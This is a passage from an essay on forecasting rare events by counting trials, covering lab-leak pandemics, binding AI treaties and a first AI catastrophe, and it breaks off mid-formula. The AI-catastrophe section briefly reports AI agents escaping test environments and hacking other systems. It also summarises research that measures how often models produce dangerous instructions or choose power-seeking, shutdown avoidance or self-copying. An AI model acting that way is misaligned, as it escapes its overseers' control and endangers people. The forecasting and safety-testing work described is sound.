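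Fouchier argued that the next pandemic was far more likely to come from nature, since natural flu pandemics had occurred roughly every 30 years. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's laboratory-year figures, the natural risk is 2 to 24 times the risk from 14 laboratories, which is much less than the "orders of magnitude" Fouchier claimed.

### Which pandemics began in a laboratory?

These counts all assume that research has never caused a pandemic, but people disagree about whether that is true. In 1977 an H1N1 flu virus that had vanished twenty years earlier reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world, mostly infecting people too young to have been exposed to it before. Its genes were almost identical to those of strains from about 1950, though flu viruses normally change every year. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* concludes that the virus had been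 in storage and most likely escaped through a laboratory accident or a live-vaccine trial.

*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) treats the 1977 flu as an accidental release. Fouchier argued in 2015 that nobody knows what happened, and that laboratories in 1977 handled flu with so little containment that the case is not evidence about modern ones. The second point is a reasonable argument for starting the count when modern containment began, which excludes 1977. But a forecaster who does so must also exclude the earlier years without a release.

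Dhawan and colleagues leave the origin of COVID-19 open. They list 70 laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, 56 of which caused cases in the community, and derive warning signs from seven well-studied ones. They intend these signs for raising hypotheses about an outbreak, not for settling its origin.

Whether either pandemic counts also depends on how the event is defined. The 1977 virus was an old natural strain, so it belongs in a count of pandemics caused by research but not in a count of engineered pandemics. COVID-19 would count as engineered only if the virus had been altered in a laboratory and had escaped from it. The table shows the ten-year chance for each possible number of past events, with one virtual success added to each number.

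| Event, and start of the record | None | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pandemic that research caused, from the first known leak in 1901 | 7.4% | 14% | 21% |
| Engineered pandemic, from 1973 | 16% | 29% | – |
| Engineered pandemic, from September 2011 | 40% | 64% | – |

A forecaster who is unsure of the origins can weight the columns by how likely each one is. Suppose they give an 80% chance that research caused the 1977 pandemic and an independent 30% chance that it caused COVID-19. The chances are then 14% for no events, 62% for one and 24% for two. With these weights, the estimate in the first row is 15%.

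The weights, however, depend partly on the rate the forecaster is trying to estimate, because the probability that COVID-19 came from a laboratory depends partly on how often laboratories start pandemics. Someone who believed that every laboratory was as safe as Fouchier calculated would need overwhelming evidence to accept that one had started a pandemic, far more than someone who started from 0.1% per laboratory-year. Two people can therefore read the same evidence about Wuhan, count different numbers of past events, and each conclude that the record supports the rate they began with.

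## How likely is a first binding AI treaty, counted in different ways?

A forecaster estimating the chance of a first binding AI treaty has to decide what would count as one. By one definition it happened in 2024, and by others it has never happened. The facts about AI treaties are public and easy to check, unlike the evidence on whether research has already caused a pandemic, which is disputed.

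### Is there a treaty already?

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that promotes human rights and democracy, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. It calls the convention the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Governments that join must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for instance by giving people a way to challenge decisions based on an AI system. The European Union ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Albania became the 21st signatory in June.

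The convention has not taken effect. According to a Council of Europe press release, five signatories must ratify it, including at least three of the Council's member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. In October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed one ratification under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, by the EU, which is not a member state of the Council. Even if the other four signatories needed had ratified that month, the convention could not have taken effect before February 2027.

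In an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, Werner (2024) wrongly said that the United Kingdom, France, Norway and others had ratified the treaty and that it would enter into force on 1 November 2025. The United Kingdom and Norway have only signed it, and France is not on the list of signatories. A forecaster who relied on that update would have recorded an event that never happened.

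| Event | Has it happened? | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| States open a binding AI treaty for signature | Yes, in September 2024 | Nothing |
| A binding AI treaty takes effect | No | Four ratifications and a three-month wait |
| States adopt a binding treaty on AI weapons | No | An agreed text |
| States adopt a binding treaty that limits the development of AI systems before release | No | Formal negotiations |

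The last two rows are separate events because of the convention's scope. Article 3 excludes national defence (Council of Europe, 2024). It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Besides the trial unit and start date, which determine how many trials the record contains, the estimate depends on how the event is defined. The definition determines how many occurrences the record contains. If a treaty already meets it, the first binding AI treaty has already happened and is no longer something to forecast.

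### Will the convention take effect by the end of 2028?

For that to happen, the fifth ratification must come by the end of August 2028, about 1.74 years from now. The convention has been open for 2.25 years. If a forecaster treats the fifth ratification as a single event that could happen at any moment, the time-invariant rule gives 1.74/(2.25 + 1.74), or 44%.

A forecaster can instead count ratifications. There has been one in 2.25 years, and four more are needed. With one virtual success added, the weight on each possible rate λ is proportional to λe^(−2.25λ). Let r be 1.74/(2.25 + 1.74), or 0.436. Averaging over the rates, the chance of at least four more ratifications in time is

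r⁴ × (1 + 4(1 − r)) = 12%

The second figure is lower because it accounts for the four ratifications still needed. It is still slightly too high because three of those four must come from member states, though 15 of the 20 signatories yet to ratify are member states. Neither figure accounts for parliaments that have already scheduled a vote.

### A treaty on autonomous weapons

States have clearly never adopted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. They have discussed one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement to which they can add protocols restricting particular weapons. They agreed in November 2013 to begin the talks.

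The latest conference, in Geneva, ended on 21 November 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting formal negotiations, but their proposal failed. According to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel weakened the agreement, which leaves open whether future measures would be legally binding.

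Suppose we want to estimate the probability that states will adopt a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2028, two years from now. Adoption means agreeing on the text, and ratification can take years longer. The table applies the time-invariant rule with five different start dates.

| Counting starts | Clear years | Chance by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research becomes a field, 1956 | 70 | 2.8% |
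| Last new protocol to the weapons convention, 2003 | 23 | 8.0% |
| States agree to begin talks, 2013 | 13 | 13% |
| A formal expert group takes over the talks, 2017 | 9 | 18% |
| The UN Secretary-General calls for a treaty, July 2023 | 3.4 | 37% |

The highest estimate is thirteen times the lowest. Starting in 1956 includes decades when no government was trying to regulate such weapons, while 2013 is the year of the first serious attempt, the usual starting point in estimates for inventions.

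The row for 2003 counts a slightly different event, a new protocol on any weapon. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, notes that the last one, on explosive remnants of war, is nearly 23 years old. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be one kind of new protocol, so a forecaster who accepts 8% for any new protocol can't also give 13% to a treaty on autonomous weapons, unless the difference comes from the chance that states negotiate one somewhere else.

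Counting from July 2023 would already have produced one bad forecast. That month António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a binding treaty by 2026. At the start of 2024, a forecaster who counted from his call would have given an 87% chance of a treaty by the end of 2026, while one who counted from 2013 would have given 23%. The year 2026 is ending without a treaty, and the second forecaster would have given that outcome about six times as much probability as the first.

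### Counting sessions

Delegates can only agree a text when they meet, so days of meetings look like a better clock than years. The expert group met for ten days in 2026, in two five-day sessions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2026 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. If it had kept to that pace since 2017, the record would hold about 90 days. In October 2026 Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair one of the Geneva conference's committees, proposed 15 negotiating days in each of the next two years. On that timetable the chance of a treaty is

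30/(90 + 30) = 25%

At the 2026 pace of ten days a year it is 20/110, or 18%, the same as counting years from 2017.

Under this count, diplomats could raise the estimate from 25% to 40% by booking 60 days instead of 30, even if no government had changed its position. More time would help if the delegates were short of it, but the United States and Russia object to binding rules as such. Løvold reports that they want open-ended "discussions" and voluntary guidelines.

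It is also doubtful that the past sessions were trials at all, because the expert group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Only the convention's members can adopt one, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes a meeting of theirs in November 2025 that lasted 31 minutes, skipped the general debate and set the dates for 2026. If only formal negotiating sessions count as trials, there have been none, and both rules rely entirely on their priors. Laplace's rule then gives a 6/7 chance, or 86%, that six five-day sessions will produce a treaty, and the time-invariant rule gives 100%.

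### Counting earlier weapons treaties

A trial could also be a whole campaign to restrict a weapon. States adopted a protocol banning blinding laser weapons in 1995, and treaties banning anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Three successes in three trials give the next campaign a (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%, chance of success.

That estimate is biased upward because it counts only campaigns that produced treaties, and failed campaigns are harder to find. Adding one failure, the 2011 attempt to agree a separate protocol on cluster munitions under the weapons convention, lowers the figure to 4/6, or 67%. Campaigns also have no fixed length, so neither figure gives the chance of success by 2028.

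The timing of these campaigns is more useful than their success rate. The landmine and cluster munition treaties came from talks that willing governments held outside the weapons convention after being disappointed by efforts inside it. Canada launched the landmine talks in October 1996, and states adopted the treaty eleven months later. Norway launched the cluster munition talks in February 2007, which took fifteen months. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

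Governments could do the same for autonomous weapons. Halfway through the Geneva conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Talks as long as Norway's would have to begin by about September 2027 to finish before the end of 2028. But the states that want a treaty have just accepted two more years in the existing forum, which makes an early departure less likely. A forecaster would also have to decide beforehand whether a treaty without the main producers of these weapons counts.

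### Why diplomacy fits trial-counting badly

The rule treats every year alike, so slightly more than half of the 13% in the row for 2013 falls in 2027. But the new agreement sets 2028 as the date for a possible accord, so nearly all the real chance lies near the end of the period. Ending the forecast in October 2028 instead of December lowers the rule's estimate by about one percentage point, but it could remove most of the real chance if the members' annual meeting is in November, as it was in 2025.

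Diplomats also build on earlier sessions, so the sessions are not independent in the way coin tosses are. According to a United Nations transcript, the expert group adopted its report on three years of work by consensus on 4 September 2026. *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) quotes Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, as saying that states had agreed on elements for a future treaty. More than 70 states declared themselves ready to negotiate. Yet under the rule, every session that ends without a treaty lowers the estimate for the next, even one that settles half the text.

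Agreement among most states is not enough. On 29 October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, in favour of moving to negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against. The weapons convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so either country can block a protocol alone. Suppose each has a 20% chance of dropping its objection by 2028. The chance that both do is 4% if their decisions are independent and at most 20% if one follows the other.

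A new policy in Washington or Moscow would change them. The next US presidential term begins on 20 January 2029, three weeks after the forecast ends. Someone who thinks that only a new administration would accept binding rules should give a much higher chance of a treaty by the end of 2029 than by the end of 2028. Under the time-invariant rule, counting from 2013, the estimate rises only from 13% to 19%.

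### What the calculation is still good for

A confident forecast can be tested against the record. Suppose a campaigner gives a 70% chance of a treaty by the end of 2028. Spread evenly over two years, that is about 45% a year. If the chance had been that high since 2013, the probability of thirteen years without a treaty would have been about 1 in 2,400. The campaigner therefore has to argue that the chance has risen sharply, and can point to the agreed elements and the 2028 date. These may be good arguments, but the talks have already missed Guterres's deadline.

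A yearly chance of 20% is the highest that fits the record tolerably well, since thirteen years without a treaty would then have a probability of 5.5%. It implies a 36% chance of a treaty over the next two years, almost the same as the estimate when counting from Guterres's call. As with nuclear use, the record can't rule out low chances.

For someone who knows only that talks have run for thirteen years without a treaty, 13% is a reasonable first estimate. Someone who has followed the Geneva conference can adjust it. The veto is a reason to go lower, as is the fact that the agreement doesn't mention legal force. The main reason to go higher is that willing states could still negotiate a treaty elsewhere.

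## How likely is a first AI catastrophe, counted in different ways?

As with AI treaties, a forecaster must decide what would count as an AI catastrophe before checking whether one has happened. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on the most powerful AI models, provides a usable definition. It covers a single incident in which a frontier model materially contributes to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

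The model must also have behaved in one of the ways the law lists. It could have given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could have evaded the control of its developer or user. Or it could have acted with no meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it. The law excludes lawful federal government activity. Because the law defines a risk, the event to forecast is that risk coming true.

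### Is the count still zero?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab. The strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). American forces were using the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, to help choose targets. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, lists Maven and Anthropic's language model Claude as the "alleged" systems involved.

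The Pentagon has not released its review of the strike. Bloomberg reported the conclusions in September, according to the French technology site article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists them as outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Maven. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

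Other accounts differ on whether AI was to blame. In the news site Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials and others familiar with the campaign say that human analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. The article adds that AI would probably not have made this error. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes an analysis that blames a database entry nobody had updated for years and targeting software that was too fast for careful checks, but not a language model. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's part in the strike unclear. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor whose entry *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026) says that AI directly contributed. The entry is partly AI-generated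 and is not the OECD's official view.

Most of these accounts agree that the information about the school was out of date. They differ over whether the software's speed and the staff's trust in it helped cause the deaths.

The toll passes California's threshold, but the strike probably doesn't meet the rest of the definition. Human officers were supposed to review every target, and published accounts do not establish that a frontier model had any part in choosing the school. California's law also excludes lawful federal activity, though Iran says the war itself is unlawful. If the definition covered any AI system that contributes to more than 50 deaths in one incident, one such catastrophe may already have happened.

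A cyberattack could also be the first catastrophe. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents. Under the law, a single attack would have to do more than $1 billion of damage, with nobody meaningfully supervising the model, so a wave of smaller attacks by human criminals does not qualify. Reuters reported in December that AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The law also lists evading control, but an escape like this counts only if the harm reaches the same threshold.

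A forecaster could also miss a catastrophe that has already happened. Developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, but the law exempts those reports from public records rules. The public would know about a disaster that killed 50 people, but might not know that a model contributed to it. The estimates below assume that no event has yet met the law's definition of a catastrophe.

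### The next year on seven clocks

The table applies the time-invariant rule to the year from December 2026 to December 2027.

| Clock | Counting starts | Past exposure | Expected in the next year | Chance in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 70 | 1 | 1.4% |
| Calendar years | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Calendar years | First model over 10²⁶ calculations, February 2025 | 1.8 | 1 | 36% |
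| Doublings of training compute | 1956 | 73 | 2.2 | 2.9% |
| Doublings of training compute | November 2022 | 8.7 | 2.2 | 20% |
| Releases of models as large as GPT-4 | March 2023 | 66 | 24 | 27% |
| User-weeks of OpenAI's products | November 2022 | 110 billion | 62 billion | 36% |

A user-week is one person using the products in one week. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in 2023, over 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. If weekly users grew linearly between these points, starting from zero at ChatGPT's release, there have been about 110 billion user-weeks so far. If use stays flat, the next year adds 62 billion, and the estimated chance of a first catastrophe in that year is 62/172, or 36%. Assuming steady percentage growth between the published points raises the estimate to 39%. If weekly users rise by another 50% over the coming year, the estimate based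 on linear growth becomes 41%.

The compute rows use Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that the compute used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, or about 2.2 doublings. Counting doublings from November 2022 at that constant pace gives the same 20% as counting calendar years. The row from 1956 adds the nearly 18 tenfold increases that Davidson counted up to 2020.

The release count covers models that took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train, roughly the scale of GPT-4. Epoch AI had found just over 30 of them by June 2025, with about two released each month in 2024. The table assumes two a month since then and for the next year. A forecaster who expects four a month over the next year would get a probability of 42%.

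The highest estimate is about 25 times the lowest. The law's wording rules out several start dates, because no incident could have involved a frontier model before one existed. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass 10²⁶ calculations was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025.

That leaves a record of less than two years, and the 36% comes almost entirely from the rule's flat prior. If the forecaster instead sets the first-trial probability at 1/100 a year, because disasters on this scale are uncommon for any single technology, the estimate is 1.0% counting from 2025 and 0.6% counting from 1956. With this prior, the start date changes the estimate by a factor of less than two.

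Counting Minab as one occurrence under the looser definition raises the estimate from 20% to 36% on calendar years since November 2022, and from 36% to 59% on user-weeks. The looser definition would also include any earlier disaster to which AI software contributed, so the forecaster has to search for those with the same care.

Chatbot use is also an odd trial unit for a missile strike, and the number of targets struck would be better. The American and Israeli campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. By July, according to O'Connor, the American commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Counted this way, next year's exposure depends on the course of the war, and another billion chatbot users would add nothing to it.

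### Why a billion uses are not a billion trials

User-weeks have a more serious flaw, because everyone who uses a model shares the same weights (the numbers fixed in training) and the same safeguards. If the safeguards have a hole, every user can reach it, and if they have none, no amount of use will find one.

Suppose one model in ten has a flaw that leads to a catastrophe once in every hundred million uses, and the other nine have no flaw. If a single model is used a billion times, the chance of a catastrophe is about 10%, because there is a 10% chance that the model has the flaw, and a flawed model is nearly certain to cause at least one catastrophe in that many uses (the expected number is ten). A forecaster who treats every use as an independent trial, with the average chance of one in a billion, would put the chance at 1 − e^(−1), or 63%.

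| Period | Every use a separate draw | One flaw shared by all uses |
|---|---|---|
| First billion uses of a model | 63% | 10% |
| Second billion, after a clean first | 63% | 0.0005% |
| First billion uses of a new model | 63% | 10% |

A flawed model would have had about a 1 in 22,000 chance (e^(−10)) of getting through the first billion without incident, so this one is almost certainly sound and its second billion carries almost no risk. This model's record doesn't change the next model's one-in-ten chance of a flaw.

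In this example the real trials are models, and a forecaster who doesn't know what share of models have a flaw can apply Laplace's rule to releases. With 66 clean releases so far and 24 to come, the rule gives a probability of 24/91, or 26%, close to the 27% in the earlier table. The record also makes it implausible that one in ten models has the flaw, since the chance of 66 independent models all being free of it would then be only about one in a thousand.

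Real models are not independent of each other either, because developers often build a new version on an old one and reuse the training methods and filters. Suppose a new model has an 80% chance of inheriting its predecessor's soundness and a 20% chance of being a fresh draw, and that one in ten fresh draws is flawed. After a clean predecessor, the new model then has a 2% chance of a flaw, so the count restarts only in part. The 66 clean releases are also weaker evidence than they look, because they contain only about 13 fresh draws. If one in ten models were flawed, such a record would still occur about a quarter of the time.

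Real flaws also differ from the example because users change. A flaw that nobody found in the first billion uses may still be found later, as attackers share techniques and companies connect an old model to new tools. A clean record with one set of users applies to another set only if both use the model in similar ways.

### Where counting uses does work

Each use of a model is a sound trial unit when the model stays fixed, the queries come from one source, and the event is something the model outputs. At Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast such events in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asking whether a behaviour that never appears in a small test will appear once the model answers many more queries.

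Laplace's formulas are useless here because, after 900 queries with no bad output, the time-invariant rule gives a 99% chance of at least one in the next 90,000, regardless of the behaviour or how careful the model is.

Jones and colleagues get more out of the 900 queries than a count of zero. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has its own probability of producing the bad output, even if the answer on the day was a refusal. They call this the elicitation probability and estimate it for each test query. Most of the danger lies in the few queries with the highest values, and those values rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. If p(n) is the level that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n

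−log p(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten highest values in the test.

Suppose that one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the output, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-ten-thousand (10⁻⁴) chance. A tenfold increase in queries then shrinks the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. If that pattern continues, the most dangerous query in 10,000 should have an exponent of about 2.7, or a chance of 1 in 460, and the most dangerous in 100,000 should have a chance of about 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have shown no bad output.

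To check the method, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all trying to elicit instructions for making that substance. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000 later queries, and the chance of at least one bad output among up to 500,000. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell-shaped curve to all the test queries instead of only the extremes. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

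| What they forecast | Their method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the later queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one bad output, from a test of 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice, when none in the test passed 50% | 0.19 | 0.28 |

The last row comes from a separate experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under thousands of different standing instructions.

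An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000. The method also errs on the safer side, since it underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, it was within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

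The test also avoids the problem of shared flaws. It forecasts the behaviour of one model. When a new model replaces that one, the developer can rerun the test on a few hundred queries instead of waiting for a new record to build up.

It does not forecast catastrophes, though. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations to at most a few thousand times as many queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. They assume that later queries will resemble the test queries, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt. Most of their experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence or keyword, as a stand-in for useful instructions. For a harmful answer to lead to 50 deaths, a person would still have to get the materials and follow the instructions successfully.

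### What forecasting panels expect

Forecasting panels have mostly considered much larger disasters than those California's law covers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%. The time-invariant rule with a 1956 start date would have given 54%. As with nuclear war, the panel did not treat the catastrophe as a simple repeated trial.

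In 2025 the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 forecasters with strong records, for the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if language models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the panel did not expect this until after 2030, but tests with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio indicated that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, could already do it.

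None of the seven clocks allows for a jump like that, but a forecaster could build one that does by counting each year since April 2025 as five. Starting from ChatGPT's release, past exposure is then about 10.6 units, the next year adds 5, and the estimate for an AI catastrophe rises from 20% to 32%. The fivefold increase applies only to epidemics, so it would be too large if most of the danger came from cyberattacks.

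The panel's figures also give a rough minimum for the estimates under California's law. The experts attributed 1.2 percentage points of the 1.5% yearly risk to AI, and an epidemic that killed 100,000 people because a frontier model had given expert help would easily meet the law's definition of a catastrophe. The chance of an AI catastrophe should therefore be at least about 1.2% a year. The 1.4% from counting since 1956 is just above this minimum, and the two estimates based on a first-trial probability of 1/100 are below it. But the experts also thought that stronger safeguards on models, together with compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, would reduce the yearly risk to 0.4%. The minimum would then be only 0.1%, and every estimate would be above it.

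## What makes one unit or start date better than another?

For a first AI catastrophe, seven choices of trial unit and start date gave estimates from 1.4% to 36% for the same year. A record with no catastrophes is consistent with all seven, so a forecaster needs another reason to prefer one. Insurers, software engineers and statisticians had to choose units of exposure long before anyone forecast AI disasters, and some of their reasons also apply to AI forecasts.

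### Count what the danger is proportional to

An insurer sets a price per unit, which actuaries call an exposure base, and multiplies it by the number of units a customer has. In 1929 the actuary Paul Dorweiler argued in *Notes on Exposure and Premium Bases* that an exposure base should rise and fall with the hazard and be practical, preferably something insurers already use. Werner and Modlin's actuarial textbook turns this into three tests: the base should be directly proportional to the expected loss, be practical, and take into account whatever base the industry has used before.

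A unit is proportional if two of them should bring twice the expected loss of one. House-years meet this test because insuring a house for two years should cost the insurer twice as much as insuring it for one. House value does not, because a $200,000 home may not cost twice as much in claims as a $100,000 one. Insurers therefore count house-years and adjust the price for value separately. Forecasters can apply the same test by asking whether twice as much of something, with all else equal, would make the event about twice as likely. Flights meet the test for plane crashes, and warheads meet it for nuclear accidents but not for a leader's decision to use one.

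The base should also change with the danger. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Ratemaking* (2001) treats payroll as a better base than the number of employees for insuring workers against injury, because both benefits and payroll depend on wages.

A practical base is one that an insurer can measure cheaply and a customer can't easily falsify. Werner and Modlin point out that drivers can understate their yearly mileage, so car insurers have traditionally counted car-years. For faulty products, the natural unit is the number of products in use, but manufacturers seldom know it, so insurers count sales. This works well for cups of coffee but poorly for lawnmowers, which people use for many years.

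Past use matters to insurers because a new exposure base makes old data hard to use and can change customers' bills sharply. *Exposure Bases Revisited* (Bouska, 1989) describes a 1980s dispute over using payroll as the base. A unionised building firm that pays higher wages than a rival with the same accidents also pays more for insurance, although broken bones cost the same to treat. Employers and unions wanted to count hours worked. The insurers kept payroll, which is easy to verify, and adjusted the rates for the firms it treated unfairly. They could do this because each year's claims let them see where the rates were wrong. A forecaster of an event that has never happened has no claims to check against, so a bad unit can go uncorrected indefinitely, and custom is a weak reason to count calendar years.

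Bouska also warns that any base is only a proxy for the true exposure. A car-month counts the same whether the car is locked in a garage, with almost no chance of a collision, or on a crowded road with a drunk driver, with a large one. Sales can fail completely as a base, because a manufacturer that has gone out of business has none, yet its old products may still be injuring people. Counting AI model releases has the same weakness. If developers stopped releasing models tomorrow, the count of future trials would be zero, though a billion people would keep using the old ones.

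For some dangers, nobody can find a good unit of exposure. Bouska lists more than a dozen things that might affect the risk of lawsuits against company directors, from the number of shareholders to the firm's response to takeover offers, and doubts that the list is complete. A company with twice as many directors probably does not have twice the risk. Nuclear war seems more like these lawsuits than like house fires, for which a good unit is easier to find.

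### Running time instead of dates

Studies of software failures support measuring exposure rather than calendar time. According to Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, every model of software failures before 1975 used calendar time, and the best-fitting curve changed from one project to the next. In 1975, John Musa proposed counting execution time, the time a processor spends running the program. This simplified the models and improved their predictions, and Lyu cites several later studies that also found execution time better.

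A calendar count treats a week in which testers ran a program day and night the same as a week in which nobody ran it. But as Musa and Ackerman write in *Quantifying Software Validation* (1989), "A piece of software that is never executed never fails." When nobody has measured running time, engineers can count what Musa's *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* calls natural units, such as telephone calls, transactions or queries.

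Running time is the right unit only if the inputs resemble those of ordinary use, in the same proportions, and the software stays the same. Testers often break the first condition on purpose by cutting out repetitive cases. In one of Musa and Ackerman's examples, this made an hour of testing equivalent to two hours of normal use. The program in that example failed 98 times in 11 hours of processor time, spread over 73 days. The average is about nine failures an hour, but the engineers were fixing faults as they went, and the estimated rate fell from 13 an hour at the start to 0.85 at the end. A forecaster who used the average would have overstated the final failure rate about tenfold. Counts of past uses of AI models, laboratories or missiles may be misleading for the same reason, because they allow for how much people did but not for how well they had learned to do it.

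### Try the clocks on smaller events

When an event has never happened, milder versions of it may have. If the trial unit tracks the risk, these should occur at a steady rate per unit.

Suppose a company has delivered parcels by drone for five years. No drone has killed anyone, but ten have crashed harmlessly. The number of flights has doubled every year.

| Year | Flights | Crashes | Expected if each year is equally risky | Expected if each flight is equally risky |
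|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 16,000 | 5 | 2 | 5.2 |

If every year is equally risky, each crash has a 1/5 chance of falling in any given year, so the chance of these ten falling where they did is proportional to (1/5)¹⁰. If every flight is equally risky, a crash falls in the second year with probability 2/31, in the third with probability 4/31, and so on, because there were 31,000 flights in all. The chance of the same pattern is then proportional to

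(2/31) × (4/31) × (8/31)³ × (16/31)⁵

which is 51 times as large. Someone who had no preference beforehand should now put odds of 51 to 1 on flights over years. The choice matters a great deal for the first death. If the company makes 32,000 flights next year, the time-invariant rule gives 1/6, or 17%, counting years, and 32/63, or 51%, counting flights.

With only ten crashes, we can rule out a bad clock but can't identify the best one. Suppose crews improve with practice, so that the yearly risk grows only with the square root of the number of flights. The crashes are 2.6 times as likely on the flight clock as on this one, which is only weak evidence against the new clock. If we use the new clock, the chance of a death next year becomes 33%.

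If the company started in farmland and is now moving into cities, each flight may also be far more likely to kill someone, even if it is no more likely to crash. The method assumes that minor and major events share a cause, and that people record the minor ones equally well throughout. If the company only began logging every crash in its fourth year, the table would look much the same even with a constant yearly risk.

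### What engineers do with many copies of a machine

Engineers can measure an aircraft's age in flight hours, landings or years. Khaim Kordonsky, who led work on metal fatigue for the Soviet airline Aeroflot, wanted to know which of these, or what combination of them, best predicted failure. He chose the scale with the smallest coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the lifetimes divided by their average. He did so because machines should fail at nearly the same age on a good scale.

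His former student Gertsbakh, in *Kh. B. Kordonsky*, illustrates this with a device whose use engineers can measure in hours or cycles. A quarter of the devices fail after 1,000 hours and 5,000 cycles, half after 3,000 of each, and a quarter after 5,000 hours and 1,000 cycles. (Gertsbakh's stated ratio for the last group would give 1,250 cycles, but the example needs 1,000.) The coefficient of variation of the lifetimes is 47% in either hours or cycles, but zero for the sum of the two, because every device fails when its hours and cycles total 6,000. If a replacement costs $1,000 and no failure is tolerable, an engineer who tracks only hours must replace every device just before 1,000 hours, at $1 per hour of use, while one who tracks the sum pays an average of 47 cents. In *Choice of the best time scale for system reliability analysis* (1993), Kordonsky and Gertsbakh found that such sums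 considerably reduced the variation in real test and field data.

The weight to give each measure follows from a formula. If X is the hours at failure and Y the cycles, the best scale of the form X + ηY has

η = (μ_Y σ²_X − μ_X σ_XY) / (μ_X σ²_Y − μ_Y σ_XY)

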